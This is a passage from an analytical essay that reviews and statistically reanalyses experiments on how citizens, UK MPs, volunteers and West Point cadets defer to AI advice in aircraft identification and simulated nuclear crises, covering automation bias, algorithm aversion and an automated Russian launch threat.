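elites: 3/97 ≈ 0.031 without the aid, and 0.031 × 2.15 ≈ 0.067 with it, which is a share of 0.067/1.067 ≈ 6.2%

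The aid therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount in both groups. We can imagine that each person has some inclination to launch, and launches if it passes a threshold. The warning raises everyone's inclination equally, but it changes the choices only of people who were just below the threshold. If many citizens and few elites are in that position, the launch rate rises by many more percentage points among citizens than among elites. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no choices, measures effects in odds for this reason.

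The two elite percentages alone do not show whether the aid had a small effect on all elites or a large effect on a few. Perhaps 90% of elites would never launch on a warning from an AI aid, while among the other 10% the aid raises the share who launch from 30% to 62%. The total would still go from 3% to 6.2%, but most elites would not have reacted at all, and a few would have reacted more strongly than the citizens, with an odds ratio of about 3.8.

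Percentage points still show how many more leaders would launch, about 3 in every 100, but odds are a better guide to whether elites give a warning as much weight as citizens do. A small study could not answer that question on either measure, because with 60 elites in each condition, 3% is about two people and 6% is about four. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking a question on which elites' answers can easily rise or fall, such as how probable an attack is, instead of asking whether they would launch.

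### An automated threat from Russia

Schwartz and Horowitz asked questions of this kind in three experiments on how people respond when an enemy hands a nuclear threat over to a machine. Their theory starts from the problem that a nuclear power may not believe another's threat to attack it, because the attack would invite devastating retaliation. A computer will launch regardless of the consequences unless it has been programmed to take them into account. A leader who switches on an automatic launch system gives up some control, which may make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called "Dead Hand". If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and found no working link to the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

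The experiments used a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

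In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if the country's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

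Schwartz and Horowitz measured the credibility of the threat by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join NATO in using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat, and they counted less support as more willingness to back down. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

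The first study recruited 800 UK citizens in September 2023, about 400 for each version. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the human-controlled one (p < 0.001, which for a two-sided test implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 5 to 20 points). Automation also raised the perceived risk of an accident by more than 13 points. The automated threat made citizens more willing to back down (p < 0.05), and 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% in the human-controlled version. Between 42% and 47% of citizens still supported crossing it.

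The second study, in February 2024, used softer wording with about 1,060 UK citizens. Schwartz and Horowitz were concerned that the sentence giving a computer the final decision had exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might let a human override it. They removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Citizens still found the automated threat significantly more credible than the human-controlled one and still thought an accident more likely. They were also somewhat more willing to back down, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

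For the third study, YouGov surveyed 117 members of the UK parliament (MPs) in October 2024, using the softer wording. Labour MPs made up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House of Commons, and Conservatives made up about 18% of each. Because the sample was small, every MP saw both versions, in random order. Comparing each MP's two answers removes much of the variation between people, which makes small effects easier to detect.

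The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the difference as 0.56 percentage points. Yet support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02), a net change of about ten MPs. If the test was two-sided, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' average answer changed by only 0.18 points (p ≈ 0.04).

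The results of the three studies, as Schwartz and Horowitz report them, are as follows:

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, stronger wording | About 1,060 citizens, softer wording | 117 MPs, softer wording, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points (p < 0.001) | Up, significant | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Up (p < 0.05) | Up, not significant | Up about 9 points (p ≈ 0.02) |
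| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | Up more than 13 points | Up, significant | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

### Why the MPs and the citizens gave different answers

The small sample alone does not explain the MPs' result on credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz report that respondents in all three studies first read a scenario in which Putin issued only a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that scenario, the human-controlled nuclear threat raised the MPs' estimates of nuclear use by 3.6 points and the automated one by 4.5 points, both statistically significant increases. A study precise enough to detect differences of about 4 points would very probably have detected a 12-point difference.

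However, the 12.3 points came from the stronger wording, which the MPs never saw. The second study is a better comparison, and its effect may have been smaller. The comparison is still inexact, because citizens read one of the two nuclear threats and MPs read both. An MP who had just put the chance at 40% might have repeated the figure to appear consistent. Alternatively, seeing both versions could have shown MPs what the researchers were interested in and encouraged them to give different answers.

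Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research in which the two designs gave similar results, so the difference in design may not have mattered much. A wish to appear consistent also does not explain why the MPs changed their answers about backing down but not about credibility. Still, the second and third studies differed in both population and design. A public sample that read both versions would have shown whether the design was responsible.

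The contrast on backing down is weaker evidence that MPs and citizens react differently. The effect had the same direction in all three studies and was significant in the first and third. The non-significant result in the second does not show that those citizens reacted less than the MPs. The MPs' result is fragile, since a strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.017.

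If the result is real, it needs an explanation, because the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking nuclear use was any more likely. The study did not test either of the two suggested explanations. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. This would require the MPs to dislike not knowing the odds, regardless of how high they thought the odds were. Another suggestion is that an unprecedented automated threat would give MPs a better excuse to offer voters for backing down, which fits the evidence that politicians consider public opinion when they think about nuclear weapons.

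Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the MPs judged the two threats equally credible because elites understand nuclear deterrence better, though they admit that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. Their public data give this explanation little support, since neither self-assessed knowledge of international relations nor of AI consistently changed how citizens in the first study reacted to automation. Weighting the public sample toward its more knowledgeable members, as a researcher might do based on Logan's results, would therefore probably not have predicted the MPs' answers. However, people often misjudge their own knowledge, and a factual test might have given a different result.

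All three studies concern reactions to an enemy's automation. The Russian system decides whether Russia launches and gives the respondents no advice. Because they had no recommendation to defer to, their answers cannot reveal automation bias.

A person's opinion of machines could even have opposite effects in the two situations. Someone who thinks AI systems often make mistakes has more reason to back away from an enemy's automatic launcher, which might fire by accident, but less reason to believe an attack warning from an AI aid on their own side. In the first study, automation raised the perceived risk of an accident by more than 13 points among citizens and by less than 2 among MPs. If this gap reflects a general difference in trust in machines, MPs might defer to an AI adviser more than citizens would. But both groups were judging a Russian launch system, and an MP who expects Russia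 to test such a system properly might still distrust a British warning aid.

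## What do members of the public do with AI advice in simulated crises?

Two experiments gave people advice from a machine, unlike the one in which British citizens and MPs judged Russia's automated threat. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, citizens identified military aircraft and could change their answers after an AI or a human adviser made a recommendation. Tao asked volunteers whether to launch a nuclear strike when an AI decision aid warned of an attack that the other evidence did not support.

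### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Kahn and colleagues date the fieldwork to 2022.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. They could go by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned at once whether each answer was right. Ten test rounds followed, with these steps:

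1. The respondent had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. An adviser, described as a member of the respondent's team, recommended an answer.
3. The respondent saw a reminder of the first answer and chose whether to keep it or change it.

The last five rounds were harder, because the picture could hide one of the three features completely.

The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. In some rounds, respondents read that the team could not be reached, and their first answer stood.

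Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. About half of the recommendations were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the adviser must have disagreed with the respondent about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, respondents switched to the adviser's answer in about 46% of disagreements.

Describing the adviser as extensively tested had a small effect, raising the rate of switching by a little under 2 percentage points for both the AI and the human. People switched more often for the human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in testing, so they did not simply prefer machines to people. Their own skill mattered more than the adviser's description. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with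 18% for those who got every one right.

### How often did citizens follow wrong advice?

A person who switches may be correcting a mistake, so a high rate of switching does not prove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguished automation bias from correction for 702 of the citizens, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the AI's answer against the picture.

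These young citizens switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds, or 9%. But the AI was wrong in only about half of the 1,592 rounds, and in that half, citizens switched to its answer about 18% of the time. Kahn and colleagues' regression model, which adjusts for traits such as age, sex and AI knowledge, gives almost the same figure (18.2%, with a 95% interval from 15.0% to 21.3%).

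They also report that citizens rejected right advice in 718 of 1,592 rounds, or 45%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because 45% is much too high as a measure of aversion. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser, one would expect 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds with AI advice, so the 1,592 rounds appear to include those in which the AI agreed with the citizen. The advice would have been right in only about 800 of them. Citizens got about half of the aircraft right in practice, so they can hardly have been wrong at first in 718 of those 800. In many of the 718 rounds, they must already have had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

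A larger problem is that most respondents had barely learned the task. Across the whole sample, they identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly with no time pressure. That is 53%, when random guessing would give 50%. Most respondents therefore gave up little accuracy by taking someone else's answer, while a trained operator who recognises nearly every aircraft could give up much more.

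### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, and that those who know a little would rely on it too much, because beginners tend to overrate their own understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

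Horowitz and Kahn measured AI knowledge on an index from 0 to 1. Two-fifths of the score came from how much respondents had heard or read about AI, two-fifths from their experience of programming and of AI applications, and one-fifth from two quiz questions. Only 25 of about 9,000 people got both questions right. Among respondents with an AI adviser, the predicted rate of switching rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

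The curve comes from a logistic regression. If *k* is a person's score on the index, and all other traits stay fixed, then

log odds of switching = constant + 1.289*k* − 1.547*k*²

The positive term makes switching more likely as knowledge rises from zero, but the negative squared term eventually outweighs it. Switching is most likely at *k* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. At *k* = 1, the formula gives the reported 16%, but nobody in the sample scored 1. The highest score was 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who scored 0.

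The estimated fall in switching at high scores is based on few people. The average score was 0.23, and three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The fitted curve is also symmetrical around its peak, so its downward side depends partly on how steeply switching rises among the many people with low scores. The location of the peak is uncertain too. In the raw averages, which don't adjust for other traits, switching was highest near a score of 0.23 and had begun to fall by 0.31. An officer who scored 0.35 would be past the peak in the raw averages but not yet at the peak of the fitted curve, so the study can't predict whether a little more AI training would make that officer more or less deferential.

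A lower rate of switching does not prove that people are better calibrated, but Horowitz and Kahn have some separate evidence of better calibration. They looked at respondents who had done badly during practice and then, on an AI's advice, either corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% among those with the least AI knowledge to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is consistent with calibrated reliance, but AI knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who know more about AI may also be more attentive or better at comparing shapes.

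Kahn and colleagues argue that the 2022 data are not out of date, because the average person still knows little about AI. They did not survey the public again to check. If wider use of AI has since raised people's scores, the fitted curve implies that most people have moved towards its peak and now rely on AI slightly more.

### The case for asking citizens

Horowitz and Kahn gave several reasons for studying the public. Relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, so senior officials' opinions matter less here than they would for a decision to go to war. AI was also too new for elites to have decades of experience with it that would make them react differently. Horowitz and Kahn also saw no reason to think that citizens would do the task differently from the people who do it in the armed forces.

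The argument about rank is sound, but junior personnel also have training. West Point cadets who later did the same task correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for citizens of similar age and education. People with better practice scores switched their answers less, which is a reason to expect cadets and citizens to react differently to advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also claimed more broadly that experts and the public differ little in the quality of their decisions. One of the two works they cite is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which studies political forecasts. Political forecasters often wait years to learn whether they were right, whereas people who practise recognising aircraft can find out within seconds. Trained operators could therefore be much better than the public at identifying aircraft, even if experts forecast wars no better than anyone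 else. Tetlock's subject is closer than aircraft recognition to judging whether a hostile state is about to attack.

Even if officers and citizens were equally accurate, they might use AI advice differently. If both groups are right 60% of the time, but the officers are sure of themselves and the citizens know they are guessing, the citizens will probably defer to the AI more often.

### An AI warning of a North Korean attack

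For an undergraduate thesis experiment, Tao put 113 volunteers in a position similar to Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications, and had one minute and 45 seconds to respond. They estimated the percentage chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

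One group saw only the indicators. Two others also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao controlled their content. After each of the first four crises, the volunteers learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. For one AI group, the assessments matched the outcome all four times, while the other had seen a high risk rating in one plainly harmless crisis.

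The fifth crisis was the test. The indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Tao reported the share of each group that launched as a percentage. Only one set of whole numbers fits all three percentages and adds up to 113 people:

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
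| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |

The AI with a perfect record raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points, but so few people launched that the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 41 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the comparison with the group that had no AI. If one fewer person had launched on the AI's advice, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction is believable, particularly since the group whose AI had failed launched as rarely as the group with no AI.

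Tao concluded that seeing the AI fail protected people against automation bias. The two low launch rates are nearly identical, but the margin of error on the difference between them is about 13 percentage points either way. An AI that had failed once could still have persuaded one person in ten to launch, and a study this size would probably have missed that effect.

Volunteers may also have deferred more than the 31% launch rate suggests. Launches closely followed the volunteers' own estimates of the risk, with a tipping point at about 61%. Someone who would have said 20% without the AI, and who moved halfway towards its 67%, would have deferred a great deal but still not launched, because their estimate would have been only about 44%. Tao did find that volunteers with the reliable AI gave significantly higher estimates of the risk.

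It is debatable whether the volunteers relied on the AI too much. Four good assessments in a row are a reason to take a fifth seriously, and an AI might detect a combination of signals that a hurried person misses. But the AI used only the 25 indicators that the volunteers could see for themselves, and four good assessments are very little evidence on which to base a nuclear strike.

### Who the volunteers were, and who would be in their place

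Tao's sample was neither a cross-section of the public nor a group of elites. 68% of the volunteers said they had no significant relevant expertise. Another 14% had significant knowledge of AI, 9% of international relations or security and 7% of nuclear security, and 9% had some link to the military. There were 18 launches in total, too few to usefully compare the experts with the rest.

Tao gave reasons why a real crisis might reduce or increase automation bias, and several concern the situation more than the person. High stakes would make people think harder, while stress and time pressure would make them think less clearly. A real warning system might process thousands of indicators that no human could review.

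Tao's other reasons concern the people involved. Leaders may be more sceptical of algorithms than the volunteers were, more willing to make a mental effort, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all, each of which would lower the number of launches. But military operators might have worked with a system for months or years without seeing it fail, and could come to regard failure as impossible. If four successes were enough to sway some volunteers, a duty officer who has worked a thousand uneventful shifts might trust the system more than any volunteer did. A head of government who first sees the system's output during a crisis would not have that experience with it.

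### Was it the machine or the advice?

Tao's experiment had no group that received the same warning from a human adviser, and Tao acknowledged that a credible human assessment might have been equally persuasive.

Research that did not involve AI shows that the options people see can change their nuclear choices. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes an experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, in which more people declined to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties chose not to strike. A recommendation to attack, as in Tao's fifth crisis, could plausibly make people more likely to attack, whether it came from an AI or a person.

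The aircraft task did include human advisers, and the results suggest that much of the effect comes from the advice itself. Among the 702 young citizens, Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference in switching between AI and human advisers, or between well-tested advisers and those still in testing. In the full sample, these differences were significant but small. But identifying an aircraft is a much less serious decision than launching a nuclear weapon, and people may hold a machine to a different standard when the stakes are higher.

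Other experiments on life-and-death judgments found stronger deference to AI, but did not settle whether people would have deferred as much to a human adviser. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. No one who worked alone chose the person labelled C, but 35% did after reading that an AI had identified C, which made C the most common choice. They said they trusted the AI, and several wrote that it could not be wrong.

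Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians and then had a robot disagree with them at random. According to the university's own account (UC Merced, *Study*, 2024), about two-thirds of participants let the robot change their minds, although they knew its advice could be wrong. That is well above the rate for the aircraft spotters, who gave way in at most 46% of disagreements. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most human-like version earned only slightly more trust than the least human-like.

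Deference varies widely with the task. People deferred to about 18% of wrong recommendations on aircraft that they could check, while about two-thirds of people deferred in the robot experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment on approving military strikes that found no automation bias, but its participants were military personnel and its task was also different. A paired experiment, giving the same task to different groups, would separate the effect of the people from that of the task.

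### The claims to test on elites

The results from citizens and volunteers support five claims that a paired experiment could test. All five could be true even if elites launch, or misidentify aircraft, less often than the public does.

| Claim | Evidence from citizens or volunteers | Result among elites that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes follow an AI's wrong answer even when they could check it | Young citizens did so in about 18% of the rounds in which the AI was wrong | Wrong AI advice causes almost no extra errors |
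| An AI adviser is about as persuasive as a human one | Small differences, whose direction depended on how well tested the adviser was | Elites give way much more, or much less, to the AI |
| Reliance rises with AI knowledge and then falls | Switching rates of about 20%, 25% and 19% at the lowest, peak and highest scores | Reliance only rises, or only falls, with AI knowledge |
| An AI with a perfect record makes people more likely to launch on weak evidence | 31% launched with it and 9% without it | The AI leaves the launch rate unchanged or lowers it |
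| One visible failure removes most of that effect | 9% launched after a failure | Elites follow the AI as readily after a failure as before |

The claim about launches would be the hardest to test, because elites are more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Suppose 3% of elites would launch without the AI, and the AI multiplied their odds of launching by about 4.7, as it did for the volunteers. Their launch rate would then rise to about 13%, an increase of 10 percentage points, compared with 23 for the volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need roughly 115 elites in each group, more than three times the 35 volunteers who saw the reliable AI.

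## Do officer cadets follow wrong machine advice less often than civilians?

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 young, university-educated citizens from the 2022 survey. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the citizens did. Two of the three researchers had seen no reason to expect such a difference when they wrote *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

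The difference in errors between cadets and citizens is probably larger than the published rates suggest. The evidence that cadets reject correct advice as often as citizens do is much weaker, because the measure of rejection appears to include people who agreed with the advice. The design also cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from other differences between the groups.

### The two groups

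The cadets were 23 years old on average and the citizens 22, but only 28% of the cadets were women, compared with 57% of the citizens. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering (59% compared with 36%). They also averaged higher on the AI knowledge index, which runs from 0 to 1, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the citizens. Kahn and colleagues recalculated the index for both groups, giving the two quiz questions more weight than in the original study. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both questions correctly, which almost nobody had done in 2022.

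The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's uses and more worried about its dangers. More citizens agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by a margin of 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' caution as support for their view that education improves calibration. But respondents answered these questions after the task, in which the AI had been wrong about half the time. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so more likely to notice the AI's mistakes, which means some of their doubts about AI may have come from the experiment.

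### How often wrong advice misled each group

The error counts for both groups come from the five easier rounds.

| Result in the easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Young citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as published | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted for other traits | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |
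| Rejected right advice, as published | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The published and adjusted error rates differ mainly because they have different denominators. The published rates appear to cover every easier round with an AI adviser, whether its advice was right or wrong. The citizens' total of 1,592 already suggested this, and the cadets' total of 516 is close to the expected number of such rounds, 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but that would have left only about half as many.

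The adjusted rates come from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice. Doubling the cadets' published rate gives 7.8%, roughly the same as their adjusted rate, as expected since the advice was wrong about half the time. Adjusting for other traits barely changed the result for either group.

Even the adjusted rates seem to include rounds in which nobody could make this error. A respondent whose first answer is wrong can't switch to a wrong answer, because the wrong advice matches the answer they already gave. The regression used 870 rounds, too many for it to have included only those that began with a right answer.

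Practice accuracy, which was 77% for cadets and 52% for citizens, gives a rough idea of how often each group began with the right answer. If half of the advice was wrong, the share of right answers that people gave up was about:

cadets: 20 / (258 × 0.77) ≈ 10%

citizens: 143 / (796 × 0.52) ≈ 35%

By this estimate, wrong advice reduced the citizens' right answers by about a third and the cadets' by about a tenth. The test rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, so accuracy may have differed from the practice rounds. But if both groups had started out right 60% of the time, the reductions would still be 30% for the citizens and 13% for the cadets.

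The size of the gap is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. A simple comparison of the published rates gives p < 0.001, but it assumes that a different person played each round. The regression accounts for the same person playing several rounds and gives a p-value of about 0.01. In a linear version of the regression, the cadets' error rate is 10.5 percentage points lower than the citizens', with a 95% interval from about 3 to 18 points.

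Wrong advice still misled some cadets, since the interval around their 8.3% is well above zero. Like citizens, these future officers sometimes follow an AI's wrong answer even when they could check it. A forecast of the cadets' error rate based on the citizens' would have been right about the direction but about double the actual figure.

### Why the equal rates of "aversion" show little

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. This would matter in practice because an officer who ignores a correct warning can do as much harm as one who believes a false alarm.

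However, these rates use the same measure that made the citizens' aversion look too high, apparently by counting people who already agreed with correct advice as having rejected it. This is an inference from the published counts, and the cadets' counts support it. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If their initial answer was correct in 77% of those, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 rounds, which would account for most of the 229 "rejections".

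Counting how often people keep their first answer can be a misleading measure of aversion to AI. Suppose two groups each receive correct advice 100 times. The first group starts with the correct answer 50 times and rejects the advice in 25 of the other 50 rounds, so it keeps its first answer 75 times. The second group starts with the correct answer 77 times and accepts the advice in the other 23 rounds, so it keeps its first answer 77 times. By this measure, the second group is slightly more averse to the AI, although it never rejected correct advice.

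The published counts are too rough to recover the true rates. If the cadets received right advice in 258 rounds, they would have needed it in about 59 and rejected it in about 30 of those, or half. If they received it in 275 rounds, which could easily happen by chance, they would have needed it in about 63 and rejected it in about 17, or roughly a quarter. By the same method, the citizens would have rejected about 80% of the right advice they needed, assuming half of all their advice was right. The cadets may have been much better than the citizens at accepting right advice, but these data are not enough to establish it.

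Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. This limitation applies to participants who disagreed with the AI, but those who agreed with it pose a larger problem. A reanalysis could exclude those who agreed, as Horowitz and Kahn did in an appendix to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

### Do cadets resist AI, or advice in general?

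The cadets' lower error rate could reflect wariness of machines or of advice in general. The rounds with human advisers help distinguish these explanations. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, while citizens switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between the groups was 5.6 percentage points with AI advice and 5.0 with human advice, so most of it was not specific to AI.

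The gap in effects for the AI label is tiny:

(6.5 − 6.1) − (12.1 − 11.1) = −0.6 points

Kahn and colleagues' summary tables show cadets switching in 14% of rounds with advice and citizens in 23%, about twice the rates they use to compare advisers. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, so the absolute rates call for some caution. But cadets switch about 40% less than citizens in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups does not depend much on which set is right.

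The stakes may also affect whether people treat an AI differently from a human. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a system for choosing targets. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This study used a different task from the West Point study and had no comparison with civilians, so it is not a failed replication. But it is a reason not to assume that cadets who treat AI and human advisers alike when identifying aircraft would also do so when deciding whether to kill people.

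The description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets more than the citizens. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For citizens, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The effect was therefore 3.6 percentage points larger for cadets (3.9 points against 0.3), with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points if the rounds are treated as independent.

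Kahn and colleagues connect this to West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", which means expecting an AI system to be as accurate as it really is. It makes sense to listen more to a well-tested adviser, but in this experiment the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so advisers described as well-tested were wrong about as often as the others. The cadets responded to an assurance they could not check, and a false assurance about a real system could mislead them more than it would mislead citizens.

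### Could skill at the task explain the difference?

The simplest explanation for the cadets' results is that they were better at identifying aircraft. Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the adviser is more likely to be right if *q* is greater than *p*.

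The average cadet's *p* in practice was 0.77, and the average citizen's was 0.52. If both believed that an adviser was right 70% of the time, only the citizen should switch. If they learned that the adviser was well tested and raised their estimate to 80%, both should switch, so the information about testing would change only the cadet's choice. Skill alone could therefore make cadets switch less with both kinds of adviser and pay more attention to testing.

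The 2022 data offer some support for this explanation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, citizens who got every practice aircraft right switched in about 20% of rounds with a well-tested AI and 16% with one still in testing. Those with low practice scores switched about equally often with either AI. So skilled citizens who had not been to West Point also responded to how well tested the AI was.

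Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their regression, and the difference between cadets and citizens remained. The scores did not significantly predict errors. This is weak evidence against the skill explanation.

Five practice aircraft are too few to measure skill well. If every citizen had guessed at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual standard deviation was 0.25, so luck could account for about four-fifths of the variance in the citizens' scores. Adjusting for this noisy score removes only part of the effect of real skill, and the estimated effect of West Point may include the rest.

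Skilled people are less likely to abandon a right answer when given wrong advice, but they have more right answers to abandon. Suppose that in 100 rounds with wrong advice, one person begins with 50 right answers and abandons 30% of them, while a more skilled person begins with 75 and abandons 20%. Both make 15 errors, so a regression on the number of errors would show no effect of skill, even though the more skilled person resists wrong advice better.

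The researchers could test the explanation with data they already have. Each respondent gave a first answer in all ten test rounds, and combining these answers with the practice rounds would give a much better measure of skill. The researchers could then compare equally skilled cadets and citizens, counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted a correct first answer.

Some citizens probably clicked through without trying, which may also help explain their low practice scores. The cadets had volunteered for extra credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the task, so the sample may overrepresent diligent students. Participants who are paying attention have more reason to keep their own answer when the machine disagrees.

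### AI knowledge and the three years between the surveys

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were better calibrated partly because they knew more about AI, but their regression does not support this. People with more AI knowledge made slightly more errors, if anything, though the estimate was far from significant (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116).

The knowledge curve from 2022 does not clearly predict the cadets' behaviour either. In the curve fitted to the citizens' answers, switching peaks at an index score of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average of 0.41. Cadets should therefore have switched more than citizens, but they switched much less. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the curve, towards accurate calibration. The raw averages fit the cadets' behaviour better than the fitted curve does, because they peak at a much lower score. The comparison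 is also loose, because the researchers changed how they calculated the index. The regression does not rule out a curve, because it tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors.

The three years between the surveys are another problem, because by 2025 students had had far more chance to use AI chatbots and see them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge come from this exposure. They still defend the comparison. They assume, without testing it, that the average person's AI knowledge has changed little, and they argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI and that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups.

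Although the task has stayed the same, people could become more or less willing to accept an AI's advice. The claim about training is circular because it relies on the conclusion that the comparison is meant to establish.

The cadets switched less than the civilians with both AI and human advisers, so the passage of time probably explains little of the difference. More experience with chatbots might make people warier of an AI, but it would not obviously make them warier of a human analyst. The same evidence counts against lessons about AI as the main cause, because such lessons should also affect trust in the AI more than trust in the human.

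### Country, sex and selection

All the cadets attended an American academy, while the citizens came from nine countries. The regression adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, AI knowledge and practice scores, but not for country. Comparing only Americans would remove this difference, but it would leave too few people for a clear answer. If the 702 citizens were spread evenly across the nine countries, about 78 were American, and they would have received wrong AI advice in about 87 easier rounds. The margin of error on the gap in error rates would be about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap itself.

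The different shares of men and women probably explain little of the difference in switching between cadets and citizens. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men when the adviser was an AI and other traits were equal. The share of women was 29 points higher among the citizens than among the cadets, which would produce a difference of only about 1 point in switching. The actual difference was about 9 points, according to the summary tables.

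Selection is harder to rule out as an explanation. West Point cadets chose a military career and were admitted by the academy, so they may have been more careful or more confident in their own judgment before training began. The cadets in the study were aged 21 to 26, and there was no comparison group of new entrants to show what cadets are like when they arrive.

### What the study can say about training

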